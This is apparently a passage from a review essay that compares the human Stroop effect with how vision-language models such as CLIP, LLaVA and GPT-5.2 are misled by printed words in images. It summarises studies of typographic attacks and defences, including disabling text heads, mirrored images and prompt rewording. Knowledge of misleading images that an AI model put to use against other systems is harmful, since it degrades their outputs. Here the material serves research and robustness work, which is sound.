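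Labuschagne and Besner repeated the test with colour-related words ("sky", "frog", "lemon" and "tomato") and neutral words such as "keg" and "table". None of these words was a possible answer, so any difference between the two groups must come from their meaning. They filled the gaps between letters with symbols and digits to make single letters easier to isolate. Small lines appeared 125 milliseconds before the word, above and below the letter positions, to show where to look. In one block of trials, the lines marked every letter and all the letters were the same colour. In the other, they marked a single letter, which differed in colour from the rest.

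In the first block, with every letter marked, the 40 people in the analysis took 630 milliseconds to name the colour of a related word and 608 for a neutral one. In the second block, with one letter marked, they took 690 and 689. The effect of meaning fell from 22 milliseconds to 1, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −6 to 8. Slower responses cannot explain this drop, because the effect in the first block appeared only among the slower responses, so the extra time in the second block should have made it larger.

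People could have read the word to some extent without showing an immediate effect, so Labuschagne and Besner also looked for a delayed one. People are usually slower to name the colour blue just after ignoring the word "sky". This delay was 30 milliseconds when every letter was marked and 7 when one letter was marked. The 7 milliseconds could easily be chance, but the confidence interval extends to about 19, so the word may have had a weak delayed effect. The results are good evidence that narrowing attention can largely prevent a word's meaning from having an effect. They do not establish whether people recognised the word without reaching its meaning or never recognised it at all.

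### Does less interference mean less reading?

Maria Augustinova and Ludovic Ferrand dispute that such experiments prevent reading. They argue that colouring one letter reduces interference only at a late stage, when the word's pronunciation competes with the name of the colour. People still recognise and understand the word, so even the complete loss of the Stroop effect would not prove that they had stopped reading. In their own experiments, marking and colouring one letter reduced the interference from colour names but not from colour-related words. Labuschagne and Besner reply that those experiments left no spaces between the letters, so people may have taken in the neighbouring letters too. When Labuschagne and Besner spaced the letters out, the effect of the word's meaning disappeared, which supports their view for words spaced in this unusual way.

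The same dispute arose over hypnosis. In 2002 Amir Raz and colleagues gave highly suggestible people a hypnotic suggestion that the words in a later test would look like meaningless foreign symbols. The suggestion removed their Stroop interference, while less suggestible people still showed it. In later studies, suggestion without hypnosis also reduced the interference but did not always eliminate it. Raz and colleagues concluded that suggestion can make reading less automatic. Augustinova and Ferrand disagreed in a 2012 paper, *Suggestion does not de-automatize word reading*. They found that suggestion reduced interference from colour names but left interference from colour-related words unchanged.

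Both disputes depend on how to explain a drop in interference, and the same question arises for models. Interference measures how much the word affects the response, so it can fall because the word went unread or because something later kept the word from influencing the answer. In people, experimenters have to infer which happened from small differences in response time or from brain recordings, but in a model they can examine each stage and test separately how well the model reads.

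### An encoder without a goal

CLIP computes the image vector before comparing it with any candidate text, so the vector for an image of the word RED in blue ink is the same whether the texts name inks, words or animals. In *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, Mao, Lin and Chu (2026) call such representations static because the encoder computes them without reference to the question.

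CLIP's image encoder receives no information about the task, so any reading it does is both involuntary and invariant in the sense used by Elchlepp and colleagues. Human reading is involuntary to some extent but changes with the task, which makes CLIP's reading more automatic. People's goals can affect word recognition, but long practice lets it run with little help from those goals. CLIP's reading is automatic because of the encoder's design rather than practice, and an untrained encoder of the same design would be just as unaffected by the task.

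CLIP encodes the colour of the letters just as it encodes the word, without intention and in the same way for every question. Automaticity in this sense therefore cannot explain why the word usually overrides the colour. The cause must be how far each one shifts the image vector, which is set by training.

The goal can still affect the result after the encoder has finished. Labuschagne and Besner describe "late-selection" theories of human attention, which hold that people process the meaning of everything in view and that attention only selects among the results. These theories are controversial as accounts of human attention, but they describe CLIP fairly well, since the candidate texts determine which information is used from an image vector that has already been computed.

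Late selection reduces interference from text somewhat. A method called Defense-Prefix adds a learned token to the candidate texts without changing the image encoder. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested it with five CLIP models on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 pictures of objects with misleading text. Average accuracy rose from 55.1 to 63.6 percent. The image vector must therefore still contain some of the information CLIP needs to name the object, even when the word would otherwise determine the answer.

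Mao and colleagues built LIVE, a system in which the instruction affects how the image is encoded. It turns the instruction into a vector, passes it through one added layer, and feeds it into the image encoder alongside the pieces of the image. They trained the encoder on about 16.4 million combinations of image, question and answer to move the image vector towards the answer to the question asked. In their example of an apple labelled "iPod", the encoder's attention was concentrated on the label when the instruction was about the text and on the apple when it was about the fruit.

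They then printed the name of a wrong category on ImageNet photographs. The ordinary encoder identified the printed word in 10.5 percent of images, and LIVE did so in 39.0 percent when instructed to. Given the instruction "Ignoring text, what is the object?", LIVE named the object correctly in 51.5 percent of images, against 48.3 percent for the ordinary encoder. Instructions evidently made LIVE much better at reading the word but only slightly better at ignoring it. The second comparison may understate the benefit, because the new training also made LIVE worse at ordinary classification. A closely related version classified 68.2 percent of clean photographs correctly with the best instruction the team found. The task-blind encoder is a design choice in CLIP and SigLIP that other models need not share.

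### Disabling the heads that carry text

CLIP cannot be told to stop reading, so several groups have altered the encoder or its input to see whether it can recognise objects without reading. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of the encoder that pass on information about text. They worked with vision transformers, in which an extra vector called the class token gathers information from the image patches and becomes the image vector. In each layer, units called attention heads determine how much the class token takes from each patch.

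Hufe and colleagues first trained simple classifiers to identify either the object or the printed word from the class token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the classifiers identified the word more than 99 percent of the time.

To find the heads responsible, they printed words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and calculated for each head:

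text score = attention on the patches with text / attention on all patches

They added up this score over the images and ranked the heads. Starting from the top, they disabled one head at a time by setting its contribution to the class token to zero, and kept it disabled only if accuracy improved on photographs with misleading text. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary photographs would have fallen by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row without improvement. The procedure selected 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest model and between 24 and 29 in the four larger ones, at most about a tenth of the heads in any model.

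With the heads active, the five models correctly classified an average of 81.2 percent of ordinary photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, but only 52.3 percent when a wrong label was printed on them. Disabling the heads raised accuracy on the photographs with printed labels to 72.4 percent, recovering about 70 percent of the loss. Some of the remaining loss may occur because the words cover part of the picture, not because the models read them. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely changed, at 81.0 percent. On other ordinary collections, the largest loss was 1.7 points, for one model on types of aircraft.

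Disabling the heads also made the models worse at useful reading. Hufe and colleagues gave the models pictures of single words and a short list of candidates to choose from. They reported that average accuracy fell from 64.9 to 43.5 percent. The two smallest models lost about 30 points each, and the others lost between 12 and 20. The altered models could still read many words.

Less interference did not mean that the model had stopped reading. Augustinova and Ferrand insist on this distinction, and here the experimenters could check it. The procedure blocks one route by which text reaches the class token, but it does not directly alter the patches. These can still carry information about the letters, and other attention heads can pass some of it on. Hufe and colleagues warn that the method may do less for generative models such as LLaVA, because these also take input from the patches.

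The researchers also studied the highest-scoring head in the smallest model more closely. It directed more attention to the patches when a photograph contained added text. Otherwise, much of its attention stayed on the class token, where it had little effect. Some photographs without added text also produced a strong response, and many of these contained watermarks or copyright notices. Misleading text became more effective when the researchers forced the selected heads to put more attention on the patches, and less effective when they forced it onto the class token, so these heads help cause the errors. CLIP has something like a switch for reading, which responds to the image and not to the task.

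These errors can matter in practice. In a CLIP-based model for diagnosing skin lesions, printed labels reduced accuracy on one collection of images from 84.1 to 62.1 percent. Disabling the model's text heads raised accuracy on the images with printed labels to 81.4 percent.

### Showing the encoder a mirror image

MirrorCLIP makes words unreadable without changing the encoder. In the 2024 conference paper *CLIP in Mirror*, Wang, Yang and colleagues start from the observation that a dog in a mirror still looks like a dog, while the word DOG becomes a meaningless string. They used CLIP to encode each image and its mirror image, then compared the two vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.985 for images without text and 0.823 for images with text.

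The method then compares the two vectors number by number, treating a position as textual if its sign differs between them and as visual otherwise. Suppose the original vector is (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and the mirrored one is (0.4, −0.2, −0.1). Only the third position changes sign. To describe the object, MirrorCLIP adds the original numbers to the mirrored vector at the visual positions, which gives (0.9, −0.5, −0.1). To describe the text, it keeps the original number at the textual position and subtracts the mirrored numbers from the original ones at the visual positions, which gives (0.1, −0.1, 0.2). Printing words on pictures increased the average share of textual positions from 7 to 24 percent.

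MirrorCLIP's object vector raised accuracy from 47.4 to 68.7 percent on three collections of real objects with misleading labels, and from 61.6 to 62.0 percent on ten ordinary collections. It identified the printed word in only 5.3 percent of the labelled pictures, compared with 36.4 percent for the original vector and 72.5 percent for the separate text vector. MirrorCLIP can therefore still read text, provided that the user chooses the right vector for each question.

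MirrorCLIP improved accuracy by only 5.3 points when the words printed on the pictures look nearly the same in a mirror, such as "mom" and "noon", but by 13.9 points when they were palindromes that do change in a mirror, such as "did". Most of the benefit must come from making the word unreadable, though the 5.3-point gain suggests that combining two views also helps a little. The method has a weakness when the text in a picture is already mirrored, because flipping the picture makes the text readable.

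Using the mirrored vector alone, CLIP identified the printed word in just 0.6 percent of the labelled pictures. It seems to have learned to recognise words only in their usual orientation. People do far better with distorted words, as Dunbar and MacLeod found with words printed upside down and backwards, and they apparently read them even when the words are irrelevant.

### Finding the text heads without labels

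Hufe and colleagues had to test each head on labelled photographs, which took hours for the larger models. Liu and colleagues replaced this trial and error with a calculation that takes less than a minute. They printed random text along the edges of 1,280 photographs. The calculation requires the location of the text, but not labels for what the photographs show.

It considers what each head passes on as well as where its attention goes. For every head in the last fifth of the layers, Liu and colleagues draw many random directions in the space of that head's output. Each direction serves as a guess at something the head might encode, and with enough guesses some will roughly match the direction for text. For each direction, they calculate how much each patch contributes to the head's output:

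contribution = A × (V − F)

A is the share of attention on the patch, V is how strongly the patch points in the chosen direction, and F is the average of V over all patches, weighted by attention. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a patch of lettering, with V = 0.9, and a patch of fur, with V = 0.1. F is then 0.5. The lettering contributes 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2. The fur contributes 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.2, which the method counts as zero.

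A head's score is the average contribution of the text patches divided by the sum of that average and the average for the other patches. In the example, the score is 1, the maximum. After averaging over images and directions, Liu and colleagues select the heads that score at least one standard deviation above the others in their layer. In those heads, they direct all the class token's attention to itself, so it receives nothing from the patches.

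Across five models, average accuracy on RTA-100 rose from 55.1 to 71.7 percent. It rose from 57.7 to 77.0 percent on photographs edited to include realistic signs, watermarks and speech bubbles, where the share of answers matching the added word fell from 34 to 10 percent. In one large model, four heads were enough to produce more than half of the improvement on RTA-100.

The table compares the three interventions. All three were tested on RTA-100, but the models and the other collections differ, so changes within a row are more informative than differences between rows.

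| Intervention | Objects in RTA-100 | Objects in ordinary images | Printed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling heads (Hufe and colleagues) | 55.0% → 68.5% | 81.2% → 81.0% | 64.9% → 43.5% |
| Object vector from mirrored images (Wang, Yang and colleagues) | 46.7% → 64.9% | 61.6% → 62.0% | 36.4% → 5.3% |
| Concept localisation (Liu and colleagues) | 55.1% → 71.7% | 81.5% → 81.0% | Not tested |

CLIP can evidently recognise most objects about as well after losing much of its reading ability. Liu and colleagues measured how often misleading words changed the answer, but not how well the altered models could read when asked to. This omission matters because their method disables the same kind of component as *Dyslexify*, so it probably causes a similar loss of reading ability.

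Liu and colleagues also applied their method to the image encoders of seven generative models, this time replacing the output of the selected heads with zeros for every patch. Average accuracy on questions about images with misleading text rose by 1.7 points at most, and by 0.01 for one model, though they describe the gains as substantial. The small gains fit the warning from Hufe and colleagues that text can reach a generative model by other routes. The language model matters too. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) found that generative models built on vulnerable image encoders are easier to mislead, but less so when the language model is larger.

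### What people can do instead

Unlike these interventions, a simpler defence has a close human equivalent. Hufe and colleagues used text-recognition software to find the words in each picture and blurred those areas. Average accuracy on the ImageNet photographs with printed labels reached 76.8 percent, compared with 72.4 percent from disabling heads, and accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed. Someone taking a Stroop test can do much the same by letting their eyes go out of focus, because blurring obscures the spelling more than the ink colour. Blurring makes the word illegible but leaves the ability to read intact.

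People can also narrow their attention to one letter, as participants did in Labuschagne and Besner's study, although they then responded 60 to 80 milliseconds more slowly. Narrowing their attention changes how they process the word, even though it is still legible. CLIP has no counterpart to this, because the task cannot change what its heads do. Disabling the heads is more like injuring the reading system than concentrating.

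The model experiments used labelled objects, where the word and the object mostly occupy different patches. In a Stroop image, the same patches carry both the word and the ink colour. Cutting the class token off from the text might therefore remove the colour along with the spelling, leaving CLIP no better at naming the ink. Mirroring avoids this because it changes the letters but not their colour. If reading prevents CLIP from naming the ink, its accuracy on mirrored colour words should rise from about 20 percent towards the 78 percent it reaches on nonsense words.

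A user could also disable the text heads for questions about objects and restore them for questions about words. The model would then read only when the task required it, but the user would be making that choice, because the encoder never receives the task.

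## Can the question or the instruction redirect the answer?

Psychologists can reverse Stroop interference by changing how people respond, while keeping the word and the ink the same. With a model, the user can reword the question. Rewording has a limited effect on how CLIP names ink colors, but it raised one generative model's accuracy from 24 to 97 percent.

### Pointing instead of naming

Durgin (2000), in *The Reverse Stroop Effect*, had people point to colours instead of naming them. Forty students saw a word in the middle of a screen, with a red, yellow, blue or green square in each corner. Half moved a mouse cursor to the square that matched the ink, and the other half to the square that matched the word's meaning. The neutral items were furniture words such as "desk" in coloured ink for the ink task, and colour words in grey for the word task.

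| Task | Neutral | Incongruent | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point to the colour of the ink | 522 ms | 531 ms | 9 ms |
| Point to the colour the word names | 620 ms | 689 ms | 69 ms |

The usual asymmetry was reversed. Conflicting ink badly slowed people who were matching the word, but a conflicting word had little effect on the speed of those matching the ink. Errors followed the same pattern, rising from 1.3 to 2.9 per 120 trials in the word task and not changing reliably in the ink task.

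Durgin explains the reversal by how well each kind of information suits the response. People can read a printed word aloud directly, but they have to translate a colour into its name before they can say it. When they respond by pointing, they can match the colour to a square directly, but they have to translate the word. *Translation And Competition Among Internal Representations In A Reverse Stroop Effect* (2003), a follow-up to this experiment, found somewhat more interference when one of the squares matched the misleading ink than when none did, so part of the interference comes from having the wrong answer in view.

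Durgin describes an earlier study that found a similar reversal with numbers. When people saw three 2s, they found it easier to say "two" than "three", but easier to tap three times than twice.

Durgin argues that these results count against automaticity and against models based on the strength of associations, such as Cohen and colleagues' network, because people have little practice at pointing to colours. The argument is stronger against automaticity than against the network. The network has no output for pointing, and someone adding one could reasonably include a strong link from a seen colour to a matching patch, since people match colours by eye all their lives.

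The results also fit Algom and colleagues' rule that the easier dimension interferes with the harder one. On neutral items, people found the match for the ink 98 milliseconds faster than the match for the word. But Durgin's words were large and perfectly legible, so "easier" would have to include the step from the stimulus to the response. On any of these accounts, the word's advantage depends partly on what people have to do with the word.

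The task can also determine whether words interfere with pictures or pictures with words. In 1984 Wilhelm Glaser and Franz-Josef Düngelhoff compared naming with categorising. Printed words interfered with naming pictures, but pictures hardly interfered with reading words aloud. When people had to give the category instead, such as "animal" for a dog, conflicting pictures interfered with categorising words, and words had little effect on categorising pictures. The usual explanation is that a word leads more quickly to its pronunciation and a picture more quickly to its meaning.

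### What new wording can change in CLIP

CLIP's image encoder never receives the question, so new wording can change only the text vectors. Suppose the image shows RED in blue ink, and all vectors have length 1. CLIP prefers the text for red to the text for blue if

f(I) · [g(red) − g(blue)] > 0

where f(I) is the image vector and g(red) and g(blue) are the two text vectors. If a new phrase moves both text vectors by the same amount, the change cancels out and the answer stays the same. The phrase can help only by changing the difference between the two texts.

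In a made-up example, an image shows the word "red" printed in blue ink. The image vector favours red by 0.10 along a direction for printed words, and blue by 0.02 along a direction for visible colours. If the two texts differ by w along the word direction and by v along the colour direction, red leads by 0.10w − 0.02v, so blue scores higher only if v is more than five times w. For a sentence about ink to change the answer to blue, it would have to make the texts differ much more in visible colour than in the printed word they match.

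Wording can have a large effect when there are no words in the image. *Color in Visual-Language Models* tested CLIP on images of coloured shapes on coloured backgrounds. CLIP chose the shape's colour for 83.4 percent of the images when the texts were about the object, and the background's colour for 81.3 percent of the same images when the texts were about the background. The image vector evidently contains some information about which colour belongs to the shape and which to the background, and the text can determine which one CLIP chooses.

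The results were very different for coloured words on coloured backgrounds. The table gives the full results for the five wordings Arias and colleagues tried.

| Candidate text | Word | Ink | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The word is written in … font" | 59.5% | 2.4% | 38.0% |
| "The color of the background is …" | 59.6% | 1.7% | 38.6% |
| "My favorite word, written in the color …" | 61.0% | 2.0% | 37.0% |
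| The colour name alone | 77.1% | 1.1% | 21.8% |
| "The text says …" | 85.2% | 0.8% | 14.0% |

Rewording the texts moved about a quarter of the answers between the word and the background, but hardly any to the ink. Texts about the ink and texts about the background gave almost identical results. Mentioning colour seems to make CLIP rely somewhat more on colour in general, which mostly favours the background. Arias and colleagues chose the wording about the font for their main tests because it worked best, though only by a fraction of a percentage point. The sentence about a favourite word comes from the earlier Stroop test by Goh and colleagues. Since rewording moved so few answers to the ink, an unlucky choice of sentence does not explain the high error rate in that test.

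Wording makes more difference on a white background, where the ink has less competition. Teker and colleagues compared each of their 90 incongruent images with two bare colour names, one for the word and one for the ink. CLIP scored the ink's name higher for three images. When the candidates were ten full sentences about the ink, it chose the right colour for 18. The extra candidates cannot have helped, because the ink colour still had to outscore the word's colour as well as eight others, so the sentence must have redirected at least 15 answers.

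In *Task Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2022), Sachit Menon, Ishaan Chandratreya and Carl Vondrick described a more general form of this problem. They found that CLIP's image vector often suits one recognition task better than others, and that the favoured task varies unpredictably from image to image. To correct this, they used a "visual prompt", a learned addition to the image encoder's input that steers it towards the task the user wants. The bias is more predictable for coloured words, where the favoured task is nearly always reading.

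### Asking generative models for the word's colour

A generative model receives the question, usually after its image encoder has processed the image. Its language model then combines the question with the encoder's output, and can in principle use the colour and ignore the word.

Teker and colleagues showed six open models their 100 images and asked, "What color is the word in this image?" They sorted the answers by whether each gave the ink colour, the written word, both or neither. The models date from about 2022 to 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

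On incongruent images, Kosmos-2 never gave the ink colour. InstructBLIP gave only the ink colour for 28.9 percent of them, and LLaVA did so for 54.4 percent. LLaVA was the only model that gave the ink colour more often than the word. GIT sometimes gave the ink colour and sometimes the word, but 18.9 percent of its answers contained neither. It also failed on two of the ten congruent images, so conflict between word and ink did not cause all of its errors.

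BLIP-2 named both colours for 31.1 percent of the incongruent images, in sentences such as "The word BLUE is written in red". This kind of answer would break the rules of a Stroop experiment, but it shows that BLIP-2 had identified the ink colour and could tell it apart from the word, which a wrong one-word answer would not have shown.

### Two meanings of one question

"What color is the word?" can refer to the color of the letters or the color that the word names. If a model answers "red" when shown RED in blue ink, the text may have interfered with its answer, or the model may have correctly named the color that the word means.

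Teker and colleagues chose the ambiguous question to mirror an ambiguity they think people experience in the Stroop task. But people in a Stroop experiment know which colour to name. Stroop's subjects corrected nearly all their errors, which they could not have done if they had misunderstood the task. Parris and colleagues suggest that people with no goal of naming the colour would probably read the word, or get up and leave. Without that goal, reading the word would be a reasonable response to an odd display.

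Teker and colleagues also count only the ink color as correct, on the grounds that the question explicitly asks for it. But a question that explicitly asks for the ink color can't also leave the choice open.

A little arithmetic shows why the ambiguity matters. Let m be the share of images for which the model takes the question to be about the word's meaning, and e the share of the remaining images for which it understands the question but gives the word anyway. Then

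share of word answers = m + (1 − m) × e

If 70 percent of answers give the word, the model may have misunderstood all of those questions (m = 0.7, e = 0) or none of them (m = 0, e = 0.7). It may also have misunderstood 40 percent of all the questions and failed on half of the rest. Results from a single wording of the question cannot distinguish these cases.

Kosmos-2 never reported the ink color, as one would expect if it always misunderstood the question or merely described the picture. LLaVA's mixed answers are harder to explain this way, because the question was the same for every image. This pattern is only weak evidence, though, since the image might affect how a model interprets an ambiguous question. A question with only one sensible meaning would be a better test.

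### Nine ways to ask for the ink

Teker and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen2-VL nine further instructions, eight of which mention ink. The percentages they report are all whole numbers, which 90 images could not have produced, so they must include the ten congruent images. The right-hand column excludes those ten, assuming that Qwen2-VL got them all right, as it did in the main test.

| Main part of the instruction | Ink accuracy, all 100 images | Estimate for the 90 incongruent images |
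|---|---|---|
| "What is the color of the letters in this picture?" | 97% | 97% |
| "Identify only the color of the ink used in the image" | 88% | 87% |
| "Return only the ink color shown in the image" | 83% | 81% |
| "What is the ink color of the text in the image?" | 58% | 53% |
| "state the ink color of the printed word" | 48% | 42% |
| "name the color of the ink, not the written word" | 45% | 39% |
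| "State the ink color of the letters" | 37% | 30% |
| "Read the image and give only the ink color" | 31% | 23% |
| "Ink color only" | 24% | 16% |

Qwen2-VL can name the ink colour almost perfectly, so its encoder must pass on enough information about colour. Misunderstanding the word "color" cannot explain its failures either, since "ink color" has only one sensible meaning. It is less clear whether to call these failures interference or poor instruction-following. Testing neutral words such as TABLE would help to decide, because a model that failed on those too would have a problem with the instruction itself.

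In the main test, Qwen2-VL named the ink color for 60.0 percent of the incongruent images when asked "What is the ink color of the text in the image?" A longer instruction, which told it to ignore the written word, reduced this to 31.1 percent. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word may have primed the model to attend to it.

The evidence for priming is weak, because the two instructions differ in several other ways. The longer one is a command instead of a question, and it begins by telling the model that it will see a single English word. Among the nine later instructions, the only one that warned against the written word scored 45 percent, higher than three of the eight that gave no warning. Those eight ranged from 24 to 97 percent, so other changes of wording can easily produce a gap of 29 points between two instructions.

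No other single feature explains the ranking. The highest-scoring instruction is a question that doesn't mention ink, but two commands that mention ink also scored above 80 percent. Teker and colleagues attribute the high scores to clear and narrowly targeted wording. "State the ink color of the letters" seems just as clear, yet it scored 60 points below the question about the color of the letters. Adding only the words "ignore the written word" to each of the nine instructions would test the priming idea.

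The numbers are also less certain than they appear in the table. The fourth instruction in the table has an estimated score of 53 percent, but the same instruction scored 60.0 percent in the main test. In an appendix, Qwen2-VL has a word match of 97 percent and an ink match of 13 percent. Without the congruent images, that is 87 word answers and three ink answers out of 90, and the ink score is far below either result in the main test. Differences of a few points between instructions therefore mean little, but a range of more than 70 points is too large to dismiss.

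### Drawing the question inside the picture

With newer models, where the question appears can matter as much as how it is worded. *What Color Is the Text?* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of asking about a coloured word. In the standard version, the image contained only the word, and the typed prompt was "What color is the text?" In the embedded version, the same question appeared in black letters inside the image, and the typed prompt only asked the model to answer the question in the picture.

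The tests used 59 colours with names such as bronze, denim and gamboge. Each test had 200 "easy" pairs, in which the word and the ink indicated clearly different colours, and 200 "hard" pairs, in which the colours were more similar. The 16 models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the tests of commercial models took place in April and May 2026. The table shows how often seven of the models answered with the printed colour name.

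| Model | Easy, question typed | Easy, question in image | Hard, question typed | Hard, question in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 4.5% | 13.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 8.0% | 12.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 44.5% | 2.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 16.5% | 47.0% | 34.5% | 53.0% |
| Qianfan-VL-8B | 5.0% | 80.5% | 11.0% | 83.5% |

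When the question was typed and the colours were clearly different, most of these models rarely or never answered with the written word. They evidently took "What color is the text?" to mean the visible colour, so a simple misunderstanding of the question is unlikely, at least for these models. The results also show that models have changed a lot since those Teker and colleagues tested, although the two groups used different questions and images.

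The easy pairs are the better counterpart of a Stroop test. In a hard pair, the printed name may plausibly describe the ink, and a model may use it as a hint when the shade is hard to name. GPT-5.2's 25 percent on hard pairs may therefore overstate how often it mistook the printed word for the ink color. Reading still plays a large part, since GPT-4o's word answers on hard pairs fell from 47 to 4 percent when Zhao and colleagues turned the text upside down.

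The accuracy figures don't measure interference well. Averaged over models, only 6.3 percent of answers in the embedded version gave the exact name of the ink colour. Models also did badly with neutral words such as HOTEL, where GPT-5.2 was right on 12 percent of the easy items. The difficulty is mostly vocabulary, because "blue" counts as wrong for denim. When Zhao and colleagues grouped the 59 names into 11 basic colours and kept only pairs from different groups, accuracy rose to 38.4 percent. The models still answered with the colour named by the printed word 21.6 percent of the time.

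In a further check that avoids the vocabulary problem, Zhao and colleagues selected the images whose exact colour a model had named when the question was typed. When the question was inside the image, the models answered with the printed word in 51.9 percent of these cases (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 67 percent). Some of the selected answers must have been lucky guesses, so accuracy was bound to fall, but a new guess among 59 names would match the printed word less than 2 percent of the time.

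Zhao and colleagues conclude that putting the question into the image makes reading override the perception of colour. They point out that the question is the same in both versions, so its meaning cannot explain the difference. But moving the question also means that the image contains two pieces of text, one black and one coloured, and "the text" could refer to either. The model also has to read one piece of text to get its task and then ignore the next. Finally, "What color is the text?" followed by RED looks like a question with its answer. A model trained on many pages of questions and answers might repeat RED for that reason, without any conflict between reading and seeing. Putting the question in a separate image, or below the coloured word, would help to separate these explanations.

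Extra colour words in the typed prompt mattered much less. For an image of the word BRONZE, for instance, one version of the prompt began with "A statue is bronze." GPT-4o's share of word answers on hard pairs rose only from 47.0 to 52.5 percent, and GPT-5.2's did not change.

Zhao and colleagues also tried warning three open models about text interference. On easy pairs, a prompt that explained the Stroop effect reduced word answers from 44.5 to 4.0 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 66.0 to 9.5 percent for InternVL3.5, and from 36.5 to 15.5 percent for Gemma 3 4B. These figures should have risen if mentioning the word generally primed models to read it. The warnings may have helped partly because they stated the task outside the image.

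Exact colour naming hardly improved, reaching 3.0 to 9.5 percent. Most answers that no longer gave the word named some other colour. Some of these may have been near misses, such as "blue" for denim, but Zhao and colleagues accepted only exact names. The warning clearly stopped the models from repeating the word, but it is uncertain how much it helped them identify the ink colour.

### The same encoder with a larger language model

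How well the language model can use the question may also depend on the model's size. Westerhoff and colleagues tested this with 1,162 photographs of objects, each with an unrelated handwritten word on a sticky note beside it. They asked "What entity is depicted in the image?" and offered the object and the written word as the two possible answers. For comparison, they covered the writing with the colour of the note.

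All the LLaVA models in the study use the same image encoder, a CLIP model from OpenAI. Used alone as a contrastive model, this encoder chose the object over the word in only 33.9 percent of the photographs. LLaVA with 7 billion parameters chose the object in 58.4 percent, the 13-billion version in 58.0 percent and the 34-billion version in 84.8 percent. With the writing covered, all three scored above 97 percent. The encoder must therefore pass on enough information to recognise most of the objects, even when its image vector is closer to the word.

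Size is only part of the explanation. Increasing LLaVA from 7 to 13 billion parameters made no difference, and a version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored only 39.5 percent. Google's Gemma 3 scored 58.1 percent with 4 billion parameters, 52.0 percent with 12 billion and 81.7 percent with 27 billion. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored 71.0 percent, below the largest LLaVA. GPT-4o scored 96.8 percent. Larger models often differ in their training too, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

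Westerhoff and colleagues also replaced LLaVA's encoder with one that had been harder to mislead in their tests, keeping the language model and training the same. The resulting model was not clearly more robust and performed worse overall. The original encoder's weakness may therefore matter less than its poor score as a contrastive model suggests, or the replacement may have needed different training.

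The larger language models were also better at general tests of reading text in images, so the models that read better were harder to mislead. Perhaps they were also better at working out which part of the image the question was about. If interference simply grew with practice, as it did when people learned to name shapes, the better readers should have been easier to mislead.

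## What takes the place of response time in a model?

In people, the Stroop effect is mainly a delay. *Predicting Stroop Effect from Spontaneous Neuronal Activity* reports a typical result: 41 people took an average of 668 milliseconds to respond to congruent items and 763 to incongruent ones, while their accuracy fell only from 94.1 to 91.3 percent. CLIP's image encoder performs the same operations on every image, whether or not the word and the ink agree, so, as Goh and colleagues remarked, it cannot slow down. Generative models also do roughly the same amount of work for each token (a word or piece of a word) they add to an answer.

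Conflict therefore shows up as wrong answers. *CogBattery* (2026) compares language models with people on a text version of the Stroop task. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6 percent on congruent items to 55.5 percent on incongruent ones, while people's fell from 97.6 to 92.5 percent. On incongruent items, the models answered with the word itself 37.6 percent of the time, and people did so 4.2 percent of the time.

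There is no fixed rate for converting these extra errors by the model into extra response time, because people with longer delays do not reliably make more errors. This is partly because people can choose how fast to answer.

### Trading speed for accuracy

Someone who waits until they are sure of the ink colour will be slow on the word RED in blue ink but will rarely get it wrong, while someone who answers on impulse will be fast but will often say "red". The word may interfere equally with both people, but the interference appears as a delay in the first person's results and as errors in the second's.

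Lee, Sellers and colleagues (2025) argue in *The forced-response method* that ordinary response times are a poor measure of conflict because, when people are nearly always right, as they usually are in a Stroop test, a tiny change in accuracy can go with a large change in speed. Response times also include more than the thinking time a task requires. In an earlier experiment they cite, people who had to answer sooner than they normally would could still answer correctly.

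Their solution is to fix the moment of the response and vary how long people have seen the item by then. They used the flanker task, in which people report the direction of the middle arrow in a row of five and ignore the others. Two rectangles on the screen filled up in four steps over two seconds, and people had to press a key exactly when the rectangles were full. The arrows appeared at an unpredictable moment in the last second. The time available for processing them was then

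processing time = time of the response − time the arrows appeared

If the arrows appeared after 1,500 milliseconds and the person pressed the key after 2,050, the processing time was 550 milliseconds. The analysis covered 126 people, who each did 480 trials.

With less than about 200 milliseconds, people were guessing and got half the trials right. From then on, accuracy on congruent trials rose steadily. On incongruent trials it first fell, was significantly below 50 percent between 236 and 415 milliseconds, reached its lowest point at 367, and then recovered. At 750 milliseconds, accuracy was 96.4 percent on congruent trials and 91.2 percent on incongruent ones.

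Guessing between two possible answers would give about 50 percent accuracy, so during the dip below that level the outer arrows must have been steering people to the wrong key. A little more time let them correct this. A test in which people respond whenever they like would have missed most of the dip. Accuracy on the two kinds of trial differed most at 391 milliseconds, by 44.9 percentage points, but when the same people took such a test, only about 2 percent of their responses to incongruent items came that early.

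Krause and Poth (2025), in *Urgency enforces stimulus-driven action across spatial and numerical cognitive control tasks*, found the same dip in three tasks without arrows. In one, five people responded to the meaning of the German words for "left" and "right", which appeared on the left or right of the screen. With little time, they tended to respond to the word's position instead of its meaning. This supports the general pattern, but because position interfered with responding to the word, the experiment doesn't show when a colour word interferes with naming its ink.

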